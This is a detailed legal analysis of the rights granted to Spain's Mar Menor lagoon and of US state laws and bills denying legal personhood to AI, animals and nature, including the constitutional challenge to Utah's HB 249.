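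That answer let the court uphold the law, but it may mean that the lagoon's rights add little to the duties that already existed. Suppose a farmer near the lagoon follows every rule on fertiliser, and some of it still reaches the water. The five dissenting judges asked whether the farmer was now liable for violating the lagoon's right to evolve naturally. On the majority's reasoning the farmer probably isn't, since the farmer has broken no other rule. The government's lawyer had defended one article as "merely programmatic" and another as a "rhetorical reminder" that unlawful acts are invalid.

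The dissenters called the law more symbolic than normative. They added that it doesn't specify whether the lagoon is a public or a private body, which determines the rules the lagoon has to follow. Three weeks before the ruling, floods had killed more than 200 people, mostly around Valencia, and the dissenters feared that someone might use a landscape's rights to block work on ravines and streams. They also thought the majority had borrowed from countries whose Indigenous traditions Spain doesn't share.

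In the ruling, the majority held that legislators may choose how to protect the environment, and that personhood was as suitable, or unsuitable, as other tools might have been. A later parliament could therefore presumably replace personhood with another tool, provided it still protects the environment in some way.

### Enforcement and the objection that the rights are symbolic

The evidence from the Mar Menor mostly supports the dissenters so far. The 2022 law gave the monitoring commission three months to form, but the government took until February 2025 to issue the decree regulating the three bodies. The government's lawyer had told the Constitutional Court that the lagoon was obviously a public-law person. But the decree (BOE, 2025) places the Tutoría partly under private law. Lozano Cutanda (2025), an administrative law professor, considers its legal nature still unclear.

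Vicente became president of the committee of representatives but resigned within months, along with its secretary, according to Murcia Today's *Resignations shake newly formed Mar Menor oversight committee*. She blamed obstruction by the national and regional governments. Citizens hold seven of the committee's 13 seats, so they can outvote officials, but a vote does not force a ministry to hand over its data or change its plans. In October 2026 the committee was still demanding information about water management, according to El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026).

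The lagoon's representatives disagree about the national government. Ramón Pagán, who heads a group that backed the 2022 initiative, told Grodira and Siyez that the environment ministry keeps the guardians informed, but that Murcia's conservative government has never contacted them. Piñero (2026) reports in *Mar Menor* that the ministry had carried out only about a quarter of its €675 million restoration plan by December 2026. The ministry announced the plan before the lagoon became a legal person, so most of this money would probably have been available anyway.

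Outside Spain, the lagoon's legal status has had little effect. A citizen used the 2022 law to request information from Germany's environment ministry in the lagoon's name, but Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Mar Menor FOI Request (Germany)* lists the request as having failed in 2026. In October 2026, the European Court of Human Rights said that the lagoon could not be a victim under the European Convention on Human Rights because it is neither a person nor a group of persons. According to El País' *El Tribunal de Estrasburgo aclara que no ha avalado la “personalidad jurídica”* (2026), the court was correcting the lagoon's lawyers, who had announced that the court endorsed the lagoon's personhood.

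Nature's rights had real force in Los Cedros, and the case helps to explain why they have had less at the Mar Menor. Mining in the forest depended on permits, so judges could stop it by cancelling them. The lagoon's pollution comes from many farms and has built up over decades, so no single order will remove it. Recovery depends on public spending and inspections by the same governments that the guardians say are ignoring them. Ecuador's courts could also rely on a constitution, while Spain's must reconcile the lagoon's rights with other statutes.

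Four years is a short time, and Ecuador's rights looked just as weak after five years. Vicente says some species that had vanished from the lagoon are reappearing, although Pagán still calls its condition critical. People are also filing ordinary lawsuits. A notice in BORM's *Resolución de la Dirección General de Ordenación del Territorio y Arquitectura* records a 2026 lawsuit against Murcia's government for failing to adopt a land-use plan for the lagoon's catchment. The notice names an individual as the plaintiff and does not mention the lagoon's rights.

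The lagoon's protection could be weakened without repealing the 2022 law. Murcia has its own 2020 law on the Mar Menor, which limits farming and penalises polluters. In September 2026 the region's governing party was proposing to reduce some of those penalties (Calvo and Almagro, 2026, *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor*). Its spokesman said that whatever was forbidden would stay forbidden. The lagoon's representatives oppose the change, but it is unclear whether they could block it in court. In 2024 the dissenting judges asked whether the national law overrides the regional one, and the majority left the question open.

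## Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee and the bills written for AI

In February 2022, Tammy Nichols, a Republican state representative in Idaho, introduced a bill to forbid legal personhood for AI systems, animals and rivers. Liebman recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that when a colleague asked, Nichols admitted nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for any of them, and called the bill "proactive". Her main complaint was that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources. She also told a Senate committee that the farm industry had brought the issue to her because it feared personhood for livestock.

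AI was one of four items on her list, and ChatGPT did not exist yet. Legislators have since written bills mainly or only about AI. Some redefine "person" in a state's statutes. Others forbid government bodies to grant or recognise personhood, and the most detailed declare that AI systems are not sentient and list things those systems may not do.

### Idaho's ban and its cut-off date

Nichols's first version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022), denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Read literally, it denied personhood to human beings, since they are animals, and perhaps to corporations. On March 1 she replaced it with House Bill 720, which changed "animals" to "nonhuman animals" and added a sentence to protect companies.

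Under the final text, which Blomquist, Long and Gladd reprint in *Idaho Legislation*, personhood "shall not be granted" in Idaho to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", whatever other laws provide. The text does not revoke the legal personhood of any municipality, organisation, corporation or "other legal or business entity" that Idaho recognised "prior to July 1, 2022". The House passed the bill 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). The governor signed it on March 31, and it took effect on July 1.

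Idaho's law does not define "personhood" or specify who may not grant it. The state placed the law among its rules on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, but the wording isn't limited to lawsuits.

The date in the second sentence could matter for new kinds of entity. Legislators probably meant to protect the kinds that Idaho recognised before July 2022, such as corporations and limited liability companies. A narrower reading would protect only the particular companies that existed before that date, and not a bakery incorporated in 2023. Legislators can hardly have meant that, since people go on forming companies.

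On that reading, the sentence does not protect a kind of entity that Idaho creates later. Such an entity would not automatically lack personhood, because the ban covers only the four listed categories. But if the legislature allowed companies that have no human owners or managers and run entirely on software, an opponent could argue that such a company is AI under another name. The legislature could prevent this dispute by stating in the new law that these companies are legal persons, since the later of two conflicting statutes usually governs.

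An AI system that acts through an ordinary company is a different case, because Idaho recognised such companies long before 2022. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest and a colleague point out in a podcast that someone could set up a corporation whose only asset is an AI model and which acts only through that model (Forrest and Caravello, *The Personhood Predicament*). In 2024 Linda Halsey argued in the *Idaho Law Review* that the state should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies. A court might avoid the conflict by treating the company as the person and the AI system as its property.

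Nichols gave her colleagues three examples of personhood causing trouble elsewhere, and Liebman, an animal law professor who opposes these laws, found errors in all of them. Nichols said that an orangutan had kept its personhood when it moved from another country to Florida. The orangutan was Sandra, but no agreement preserved her personhood, and an Argentine appeals court had already vacated the part of the ruling that recognised her as a person. Nichols also said that a tree had received personhood and owned a house. According to local legend, a man in Athens, Georgia, deeded an oak to itself in 1832, along with the land within eight feet of it, but no judge has ever ruled on the tree's status. Finally, she said that a robot brothel in Texas was about to give its robots workers' rights. A company did plan a robot brothel in Houston in 2018, and the city banned it, but there is no sign that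 anyone proposed rights for the robots.

The farm industry had better grounds for worry than these stories. Happy the elephant's case was then before New York's highest court, and the judges who ruled against her also feared that a win would lead to claims for farm animals.

### How North Dakota's ban became a definition

Representative Cole Christensen's bill, introduced in North Dakota in January 2023, was broader than Idaho's. It declared an individual's rights "superior and not equal to" AI, animals, inanimate objects, parts of the environment, corporations and government bodies. It denied personhood and "any right personhood entails" to all of them. The introduced text also had a clause preserving the status of existing legal persons, in almost the same words as Idaho's.

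The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) record Christensen's testimony. He had read a World Economic Forum article about making nature a legal person, and another article suggesting that a legislature could make AI a legal person so that it could hold patents as an inventor. He also worried about a separate bill that session whose definition of "person" ended with "other legal entity". He expected people to use that definition to change the word's meaning throughout state law.

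In March the Senate Judiciary Committee considered an amendment, prepared for Christensen, that would have exempted corporations and government bodies from the ban. Instead, it replaced the entire bill with a change to the state's general definition of "person". The House accepted the new version by 85 votes to 5, according to LegiScan's *ND HB1361* (2023).

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* defines a person as an individual, an organisation or a government body. It excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" from the term. The bill omits Idaho's qualifier "nonhuman" before "animal", but human beings still count as persons because they are individuals.

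North Dakota's law is weaker than Idaho's. It defines a word in the state's statutes, and the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the code. Liebman therefore leaves North Dakota out of his study of laws against nonhuman personhood. The code also defines "organization" to include "any legal or commercial entity", with no cut-off date, so a new kind of company would probably have less difficulty there than in Idaho.

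Some supporters seem to have missed the change. A representative of the Center for Self Governance, which had promoted the bill, discussed the new law on a podcast. The podcast's description, in Irida TV's *HISTORIC*, quotes a sentence the Senate had deleted, which placed individuals above corporations and governments.

### Tennessee's law for machines

Tennessee is the only one of the four states whose law covers machines and nothing else. The law's Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, had earlier sponsored a similar bill, *House Bill 2817*, which would have defined "life" as something that animals and plants have and AI does not.

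In February 2025 Pody and Representative Michele Reneau, both Republicans, filed a longer bill. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) excluded AI from the meaning of "person", "life" and "natural person". It also defined "human being" to include the unborn from fertilisation onwards. (The new definition of "life" referred only to animals, so plants had dropped out.)

The bill made no progress for a year. On April 6, 2026, the Senate adopted an amendment that removed everything except the change to "person", as LegiList's *SB 837* records. The Senate passed the shortened bill the same day by 26 to 6, and the House passed it two days later by 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy. The law took effect on April 23, according to Orrick's *Tennessee*.

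According to FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted version, a "person" in Tennessee's code does not include AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". Unlike Idaho and North Dakota, Tennessee did not mention animals or the environment.

The amendment also kept the law out of the abortion debate. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but recognise embryos or the unborn in other laws, a combination that *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines. Tennessee's original bill would have done both in one statute.

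In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors justified the bill by citing companies that had appointed AI chief executives, a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run an AI system for office, and teenagers who killed themselves after forming attachments to chatbots. Pody also wanted to separate AI from "God-created life".

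The law does little about the deaths, because a chatbot can harm a teenager whether or not it is a legal person. A separate Tennessee law, which took effect in July 2026, addresses a related danger more directly. It forbids companies to advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, with a $5,000 penalty for each violation.

### Bills that list what AI may not do

Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further than any of the enacted laws. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that the bills call AI systems "non-sentient entities" and list things these systems cannot do, such as marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm.

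Ohio's House Bill 469, sponsored by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, is the best known of these bills. Under it, no AI system "shall be considered" conscious or self-aware, or to have any comparable trait of a living thing. An AI system could not marry a human or another AI system, own or control property, or serve as a company's officer, director or manager. If an AI system caused harm, its owner or the user who directed it would be responsible.

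A list like this avoids some of the uncertainty about what personhood means. Lawyers could argue over whether owning a bank account made an AI system a legal person, but under Ohio's bill they wouldn't need to, because it forbids the ownership itself. The ban on AI directors and managers also partly addresses the problem of a company that acts only through an AI model, because a human would have to hold those positions.

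Missouri's bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would have declared that AI systems are not conscious, sentient or self-aware, and barred them from marrying or holding any other legal rights or responsibilities.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed nearly the opposite in the *Financial Times* in June 2026, calling for limited-liability "automated companies" that AI systems or robots could run without human employees. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal status for such companies could give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Idaho's example in 2022 was a brothel that never opened, and this exchange makes the American sponsors' concern less far-fetched than it was then.

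### Counting the states

AI Frontiers counted bills in 12 states on September 1, 2026, of which four had become law. Most state legislatures finish their main business well before September, so the number of enacted laws is unlikely to have changed much since then. The main laws and bills are these:

| State | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | Forbids granting personhood | Law since July 2022 |
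| North Dakota, HB 1361 | Redefines "person" | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah, HB 249 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee, SB 837 | Redefines "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2029 | Copies Utah | No recorded action after February 2025 |
| South Carolina | Copies Utah | Not law by September 2026 |
| Missouri | Declares AI non-sentient; a list copied from Utah also appeared there | Not law by September 2026 |
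| Ohio, HB 469 | Declares AI non-sentient and lists prohibited acts | Stalled in committee by June 2026 |
| Wisconsin, AB 959 | Declares AI non-sentient and denies it rights | Not law by September 2026 |
| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026; not law by September |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person | Announced in September 2026 |

Published counts of these laws differ mainly because of their dates and what they include. Liebman counts two, Idaho's and Utah's. He excludes North Dakota's because it is only a definition. His article appeared in the same month as Tennessee's law. He also leaves out Florida's ban on local rights for nature because it limits what cities and counties may do without declaring who is a person. Forrest and Caravello count three laws because they omit North Dakota's. The Regulatory Review refers to at least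 nine states with laws or bills, but it lists Tennessee's bill as pending and omits Wisconsin.

Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative from Lexington, proposed the Kentucky law. It would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

### Why legislators support the bills

The sponsors' reasons have changed over time. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Nichols wanted to prevent future environmental protections that relied on giving animals or objects some of a person's rights (*Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, East Idaho News). The Idaho Freedom Foundation supported her bill as a defence of the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. A year later, *House Bill 1361*, a page urging support for North Dakota's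 bill, made a similar argument, warning of a global push to give bodies of water personhood and so limit access to resources.

By 2026, the usual reason for these bills was liability. Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI". In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the law professor Sital Kalantry said that if a self-driving car were a legal person, someone it injured might be unable to sue the manufacturer.

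That could happen only if a court or legislature first made the car a person and then released the manufacturer from liability, and no American court has taken the first step. The law can already hold several parties responsible for one accident, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* points out, so a ban on personhood doesn't make a company any more liable. Michael Froomkin, another law professor, told SAN that a more pressing problem is whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service, because very different liability rules apply to each. A ban on personhood doesn't settle that question.

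Supporters have given religious reasons for the bills from the beginning. The North Dakota Family Alliance testified that personhood belongs to those with "God-given inalienable rights". When asked how he could know that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image. He also told reporters that a donkey that could speak would still not be human.

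### Copied text and missing opponents

Several of these bills share their wording. North Dakota's original bill borrowed Idaho's clause on existing entities. The Washington and South Carolina bills and one Missouri bill use the same definitions and list of eleven nonhuman categories as Utah's law. In North Dakota, three residents sent letters containing the same sentence about computers, animals and nature degrading human dignity, so they probably used a template.

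The Regulatory Review describes the bills as coordinated model legislation, which it notes is standard practice in American politics. Legislators can take a bill from another state's website, so identical text proves copying but not that one organisation coordinated the bills.

Organised opposition has been weak. In North Dakota, the Catholic Conference spoke against the bill at the Senate hearing, and the Chamber of Commerce was neutral. No AI company or research group appears in the committee records. One electrical engineer wrote in support of the ban, warning that people could copy an AI program in a few clicks and that its victims might find no person to sue or bank account to collect from. In Idaho, Senator Michelle Stennett asked why corporations could be persons if nothing else nonhuman could, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations.

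North Dakota removed corporations from its list of exclusions within weeks but kept AI on it. Nobody who testified asked for AI to be removed, since few people had anything to lose from its exclusion in 2023. For the same reason, the votes are poor evidence of how legislators would decide if AI personhood became a practical question.

The votes in Idaho and Utah mostly followed party lines. Across both states, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bans and Democrats 34 to 3 against. But the House votes on AI bills in Tennessee and Oklahoma were so lopsided that many Democrats must have voted in favour. Democrats may find a ban easier to support when it doesn't also rule out rights for rivers.

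### Whether a statute can settle consciousness

A legislature can tell courts to treat an AI system as unconscious, even though a law cannot make it unconscious. Statutes often work this way. Under the Copyright Act, for example, an employer is considered the author when an employee creates a work as part of the job. Ohio's phrase "shall be considered" can be read as the same kind of instruction to judges.

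Claggett seems to mean more than that, since he has said that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". That prediction goes well beyond the evidence. Legislatures do write scientific findings into law, for example when they define death or intoxication. The Regulatory Review points out that those definitions rest on broad scientific agreement, which does not exist for consciousness. The definitions also supply a test. A doctor examines each patient before declaring death, whereas Ohio's bill would apply one answer to every AI system, including those not yet built.

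In a survey of 582 AI researchers cited by The Regulatory Review, the median respondent put the chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade at 25 to 30 percent. That estimate favors Claggett's position for the next ten years. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it is a forecast by people whose expertise is in building AI systems rather than in consciousness. But a chance of roughly one in four is too high to justify a permanent declaration, and none of these bills has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science.

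Supporters could reply that a false declaration would do no harm today. The Regulatory Review itself accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. A rule that courts can apply without philosophical testimony is also practical, and a later legislature could change it.

Still, the sponsors don't need the declaration to achieve their main aim, since companies can be liable without being conscious. Ohio's legislators could delete the sentence about consciousness and keep both the rule that owners and users answer for harm and the bans on AI owning property or marrying. The bill would still hold companies just as responsible.

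The declaration might also discourage officials from studying the question. The Regulatory Review compares it with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to use certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent and stayed low for over two decades. The comparison is loose because Congress controlled the agency's budget, while these state bills do not restrict research money. A state agency might still be reluctant to study whether AI systems can suffer if its legislature had declared that they cannot.

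None of the four enacted laws declares that AI is non-sentient. Tennessee's bill came closest with its definition of "life", which the Senate removed before the final vote.

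## Utah's ban and the lawsuit against it

Of the four enacted bans, Utah's is the most explicit about whom it binds. House Bill 249, passed in 2024, names courts, city councils and the Legislature itself. Idaho's ban does not specify who is barred from granting personhood, and North Dakota and Tennessee only redefined a word. An animal rights group has sued to overturn Utah's law, and the state's lawyers have had to explain in court how permanent they think the ban is.

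### An elephant, a river and the Great Salt Lake

Representative Walt Brooks, a Republican from St. George, sponsored the bill. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports two of his examples. A group had tried and failed to free an elephant from a New York zoo, and a town in Brazil had used personhood to keep a river flowing to Indigenous communities. At a legislative hearing, Brooks said that people felt bad for the elephant, Happy, and were "trying to get it personhood status", although New York's highest court had rejected her case more than 18 months earlier.

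Representative Norm Thurston, another Republican, said giving such things a person's rights would create "a whole morass of problems". He thought legislators had better tools for protecting them. The coalition Save Our Great Salt Lake opposed the bill because personhood might have helped get more water to the lake. Every member of the public who spoke at the House committee's hearing opposed the bill, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)*.

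The House passed the bill 58 to 11 on January 30, 2024, and the Senate later passed it 19 to 6 along party lines. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on March 21, and it took effect on May 1. AI comes first on the bill's list, but the remarks by Brooks that reporters and lawyers have quoted are about animals, rivers and personhood in general.

### What the law forbids

Under section 63G-32-102 of the Utah Code, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing. (The court papers cite an earlier number, 63G-31.) Ten of them are artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The eleventh is any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not human. Biologists usually sort all cellular life into three domains, so this covers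 fungi, bacteria and almost any other living thing not already listed.

The law has to bar governments from both "granting" and "recognizing" personhood. A city council that gives a lake rights is granting it a new status, but a judge who rules for an elephant would probably say that the common law already protected her.

"Governmental entity" covers courts, the Legislature, the legislative bodies of local governments, and any other state or local body that can make rules or decide cases. A licensing agency therefore cannot make an AI system a legal person by regulation. The definition does not mention voters who pass a law by ballot initiative. The law has no penalty or enforcement procedure, so it matters mainly when someone relies on it in a lawsuit, for example to have a claim dismissed or an ordinance declared invalid.

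The law defines "land" and "body of water" but not "artificial intelligence". A judge would have to decide whether the term covers, say, a computer built partly from living human cells. The Nonhuman Rights Project raises a similar problem about animals into which researchers have inserted human cells.

The definition of legal personhood is a bigger problem. The law defines it as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of a person other than an individual. This could mean all of those rights and obligations or any one of them, and the ban is much wider if one is enough.

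The Nonhuman Rights Project relies on the traditional view of personhood, under which holding one legal right is enough to be a person. The Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* comes closer to requiring a full set of rights, since it describes personhood as a status "with all its associated rights". The ban's opponents therefore give it a wider scope than its defenders do. This is risky for the group, because if the courts accept its definition but reject its constitutional challenge, it will have helped to establish that no animal in Utah can hold any legal right.

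### Whether corporations are still persons

Idaho's ban has a sentence protecting companies, and North Dakota's definition of "person" includes organisations, but Utah's law has neither provision. A company is not a human being, and someone could argue that it is an "inanimate object". The complaint says the law's vague language has put corporate personhood in doubt.

According to a news article that the complaint quotes, Brooks said that only human beings should have personhood, but would not say whether corporations should lose theirs. He described the bill's intent as "to define personhood as a human being".

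Corporations almost certainly keep their legal personhood, though. The list doesn't mention them, and the legislature would presumably have said so if it had meant to exclude them. The law's definition refers to the rights of "a person other than an individual", which makes sense only if such persons exist. Corporations also qualify under the reading that the Office of the Utah Attorney General gives in its motion, that the law reserves personhood for humans and for entities that the legislature and common law explicitly recognise.

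The Nonhuman Rights Project is itself a Massachusetts corporation. Utah's lawyers gave several reasons why it could not bring the lawsuit, but they did not argue that H.B. 249 had stopped it from being a legal person.

### The lawsuit

The Nonhuman Rights Project (2024) announced in July 2024 that it would sue. On January 29, 2025, it filed its complaint with Joel Ban, a Utah lawyer, against the state, the governor and the attorney general. The case went to Judge Robert Faust of the state district court in Salt Lake City.

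The group wants the judge to declare H.B. 249 unconstitutional, and this time it is not suing on behalf of a particular animal. The ruling would let Utah's courts consider whether an animal has any rights, but would not itself grant any. Because the group is challenging the whole law, a complete victory would also end the ban on AI personhood.

In challenges of this kind, Utah courts have often required the plaintiff to show that a law could not be valid in any circumstances. The state says H.B. 249 easily survives that test, because Utah can surely forbid animals to vote or make contracts, or "an ant and an aardvark" to marry. The group replies that the law forbids all recognition of nonhuman persons at once, rather than forbidding these things one by one, and it wants the judge to decide whether the constitution allows such a blanket ban. The group also points out that Utah's Supreme Court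 declined to apply the strict test in a 2006 case.

### Whether legislators may tell judges what to decide

Utah's constitution divides the government into three departments and forbids officials in one from exercising the functions of another. The group argues that creating and changing common-law rights is a core function of courts, so the Legislature broke this rule by deciding every personhood claim in advance. Judges would have to follow the 2024 decision for decades, "in a context none of us can foretell or imagine".

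The state answers that legislatures may override common law. It cites a 2019 case about public access to streams, in which Utah's Supreme Court wrote that the legislature was "free to override" the court's analysis if the rule came only from common law.

The Nonhuman Rights Project accepts that the legislature has broad power to change or reverse common-law decisions, but it objects that H.B. 249 takes a whole subject away from the courts before they have decided anything. That difference is real, but it probably does not make the law unconstitutional, because it is hard to see why legislators who could reverse a ruling in an elephant's favor could not also prevent one.

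In its complaint, the group also notes that Utah adopted the common law by statute in 1898, and that the common law governs cases unless specific legislation displaces it. The group says H.B. 249 is not such legislation. But the statute seems specific enough, since it names eleven categories and forbids courts to recognise them as persons.

The group's separate claim about "judicial function" relies on *Vega v. Jordan Valley Medical Center*, another 2019 case. A widow sued over her husband's death after a routine gallbladder operation, but the trial court dismissed her case because she didn't have a certificate that state law required her to get from a licensing agency first. Utah's Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it let an agency make the final decision on a malpractice claim, which only judges may do. The Nonhuman Rights Project argues that the 2024 Legislature likewise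 decided claims that belong to the courts.

The comparison is weak. The agency in *Vega* examined one woman's claim and decided that it lacked merit, whereas H.B. 249 sets a general rule for judges to apply. Legislatures often do this, for example when they set a deadline for filing lawsuits. As the state points out, judges also keep the power to interpret H.B. 249 and decide whether it is constitutional.

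The state was less convincing when it argued that the whole dispute was a political question, one that courts should leave to elected officials. It said judges have no workable standard for deciding which animals deserve rights, and asked whether dolphins deserved them more than dogs, and dogs more than squirrels. But Judge Faust only has to compare a statute with the constitution, which is ordinary work for a court.

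The state argues in its motion that the legislature may override a decision grounded in common law "and not the constitution". Under that reasoning, if Utah's Supreme Court ever held that the state constitution protected some nonhuman entity, H.B. 249 could not undo the ruling, even though the ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

### "Not set in stone"

The group also claims that H.B. 249 binds future legislatures. Utah's constitution provides that "No law shall be passed granting irrevocably any franchise, privilege or immunity." In its complaint, the group relies on Chief Justice McDonough's 1948 warning against unrepealable laws, which he gave in a case about a 99-year lease of land for a pioneer museum. He concluded that the lease would be unconstitutional if it stopped later legislatures from checking that the land still served its public purpose. The group argues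 that H.B. 249 takes personhood "off the proverbial table for all time", even though artificial general intelligence may be only decades away.

The state calls this "flat wrong". It says H.B. 249 is not "set in stone" and nothing in it prevents later legislatures from "readily amending or repealing" it.

The group replies by pointing to the ban's list of governmental entities that may not grant personhood, which includes "the Legislature" with no time limit. The group argues that the ban therefore forbids lawmakers from doing something the constitution allows.

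The state is right that H.B. 249 doesn't formally bind later legislatures, even though the ban includes the word "Legislature", because one legislature can't bind the next. Legislators can repeal the law by majority vote, or pass a new one saying that a certain kind of AI system is a legal person despite section 63G-32-102. The constitutional provision the group cites also seems to be the wrong one, since it forbids irrevocable grants and H.B. 249 doesn't grant anything.

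The word may still have a small effect. If Utah passed a law in 2030 letting AI systems hold money "in their own name" but not mentioning personhood, a judge would probably try to reconcile the two laws, perhaps by treating the money as belonging to the system's owner. Future legislators would therefore need to state clearly that they meant to create a new legal person, which would take one sentence in the bill. Federal courts already require similar clarity before they let animals sue.

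Utah's Legislature can reopen the question of AI personhood whenever it has the votes, but judges, city councils and agencies must obey the ban until legislators change it or a court strikes it down. The Regulatory Review writes that laws like Utah's close the question "permanently", which is too strong for the Legislature but closer to the truth for the others.

The Nonhuman Rights Project correctly describes how H.B. 249 restricts judges, though it will probably fail to show that the restriction is unconstitutional. Before May 2024, a Utah judge could have become the first in America to recognise an animal as a legal person, which the law now forbids. The state says that the law "merely codifies" existing law, because no American court has recognised an animal as a legal person. The group concedes that Utah's courts might never have done so, but argues that forbidding them to is very different.

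### Pet trusts

In its remaining claim, the Nonhuman Rights Project argues that a Utah animal with a pet trust already has a right to the money and is therefore a legal person for that one purpose. A judge who enforced the trust would then be recognising an animal as a person, which H.B. 249 forbids.

If so, the law may violate the constitution's open courts clause, which promises "every person" a remedy for injuries to body, property or reputation. Utah's courts apply a test from a 1985 case about a fatal plane crash:

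1. Has the legislature abolished a legal claim?
2. If it has, does the law give the injured person a reasonable alternative?
3. If there is no alternative, was the legislature getting rid of a clear social or economic evil in a reasonable way?

The group says that H.B. 249 abolished claims to enforce pet trusts without replacing them, and that caring for pets is not an evil.

The state replies that the clause protects people. The word "person" appears in it five times, and H.B. 249 doesn't keep any human out of court. The state adds that several justices of Utah's Supreme Court have criticised the 1985 test, though it remains the law. The group agrees that the clause covers only persons, but says the word includes any holder of a right. It quotes a 1995 opinion in which Utah's Supreme Court said the meaning of "person" in the clause had evolved.

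Both sides' arguments are partly circular. The state assumes that an animal cannot be a person under the clause, and the group assumes that a trust makes an animal one.

A judge could avoid the problem by holding that H.B. 249 does not affect pet trusts. American pet trust laws usually let a human enforce the trust for the animal, and a court can order a trustee to pay a vet's bill without deciding whether the animal is a legal person. Nobody seems to have wanted the bill to abolish pet trusts, and Utah's courts resolve doubts in favour of a law's validity, so they would have good reason to choose this reading.

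Still, the state's motion gives an example of how the problem could arise. A disgruntled relative challenges a parent's will because the money goes to a pet trust, and the state acknowledges that the dispute would probably involve H.B. 249. The relative could argue that the ban stops the court from recognising the pet's claim. The law's first practical effect might then be on someone's inheritance, although Brooks justified it by citing an elephant in New York.

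### A second law that makes the first harder to challenge

Judge Faust may never rule on these claims, because he first has to decide whether the plaintiffs have standing. They rely on what is often called public-interest standing, the alternative route that let the Sierra Club challenge a power plant. They do not claim to meet Utah's traditional test, which requires a personal injury.

The plaintiffs' main precedent for constitutional claims is *Gregory v. Shurtleff*, a 2013 case in which legislators, officials and self-described "good citizens" challenged an education law. Utah's Supreme Court let them argue that legislators had broken constitutional rules about how to pass a bill, but refused standing for their claims about who controls public education. The Nonhuman Rights Project says its claims are of the kind the court allowed, because they concern the limits of legislative power.

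The state argues that other people, such as someone setting up a pet trust, have a greater interest. It also says the issue lacks public importance because there is "no public clamor" for giving animals human rights. The group has a good answer to the second point, since Brooks himself called nonhuman personhood "really quite a big issue" that was "happening all over the country" at a Senate committee hearing.

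While the lawsuit was under way, the Legislature changed the rules on standing through Senate Bill 203, which had nothing to do with animals or AI. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that the bill followed lawsuits in which Planned Parenthood had blocked a ban on most abortions, and groups including the League of Women Voters had stopped legislators from giving themselves more power to repeal voters' initiatives. The sponsor, Senator Brady Brammer, said he was worried about "lawfare" and wanted lawsuits to be about actual injuries to Utahns. Katie Wright, who runs a group against gerrymandering, objected that the bill took power from the courts and gave it to the Legislature.

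The law took effect on May 7, 2025. Under the Utah Legislature's *Right to Sue and Be Sued* (2025), anyone bringing a "private right of action" must meet the traditional test unless a statute specifically lets them sue. An association suing for a member must show that the member passes this test and has agreed to the lawsuit. Someone asserting another person's constitutional rights must also show that that person has no way to sue. If a plaintiff can't meet these requirements, the judge must dismiss the case.

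The state cited S.B. 203 in March 2025, before the law took effect. The state argued that the law ends public-interest standing and that a plaintiff needs standing throughout a case, so the group's lawsuit would have to end.

The group gave two main answers. First, Utah's statutes do not apply retroactively unless their text provides for it, and S.B. 203's does not. This argument is strong because the group sued more than three months before the law took effect. Second, the group argued that a private right of action means a lawsuit over someone's violation of a statute, not a challenge to the statute itself. This argument is less certain because S.B. 203 refers several times to private rights of action that assert constitutional rights, so its drafters seem to have meant the term more broadly.

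If the state's reading is correct, S.B. 203 will hinder the next challenger more than this one. It defines a "plaintiff" as a person who sues and a "third party" as a person other than the plaintiff. An elephant would have an obvious interest in overturning H.B. 249, but that law forbids a court to recognise her as a person, so she could not be a plaintiff. An advocacy group could not easily sue over her rights either, because she would not count as a third party. Nobody seems to have planned for the two laws together to exclude the beings most directly affected.

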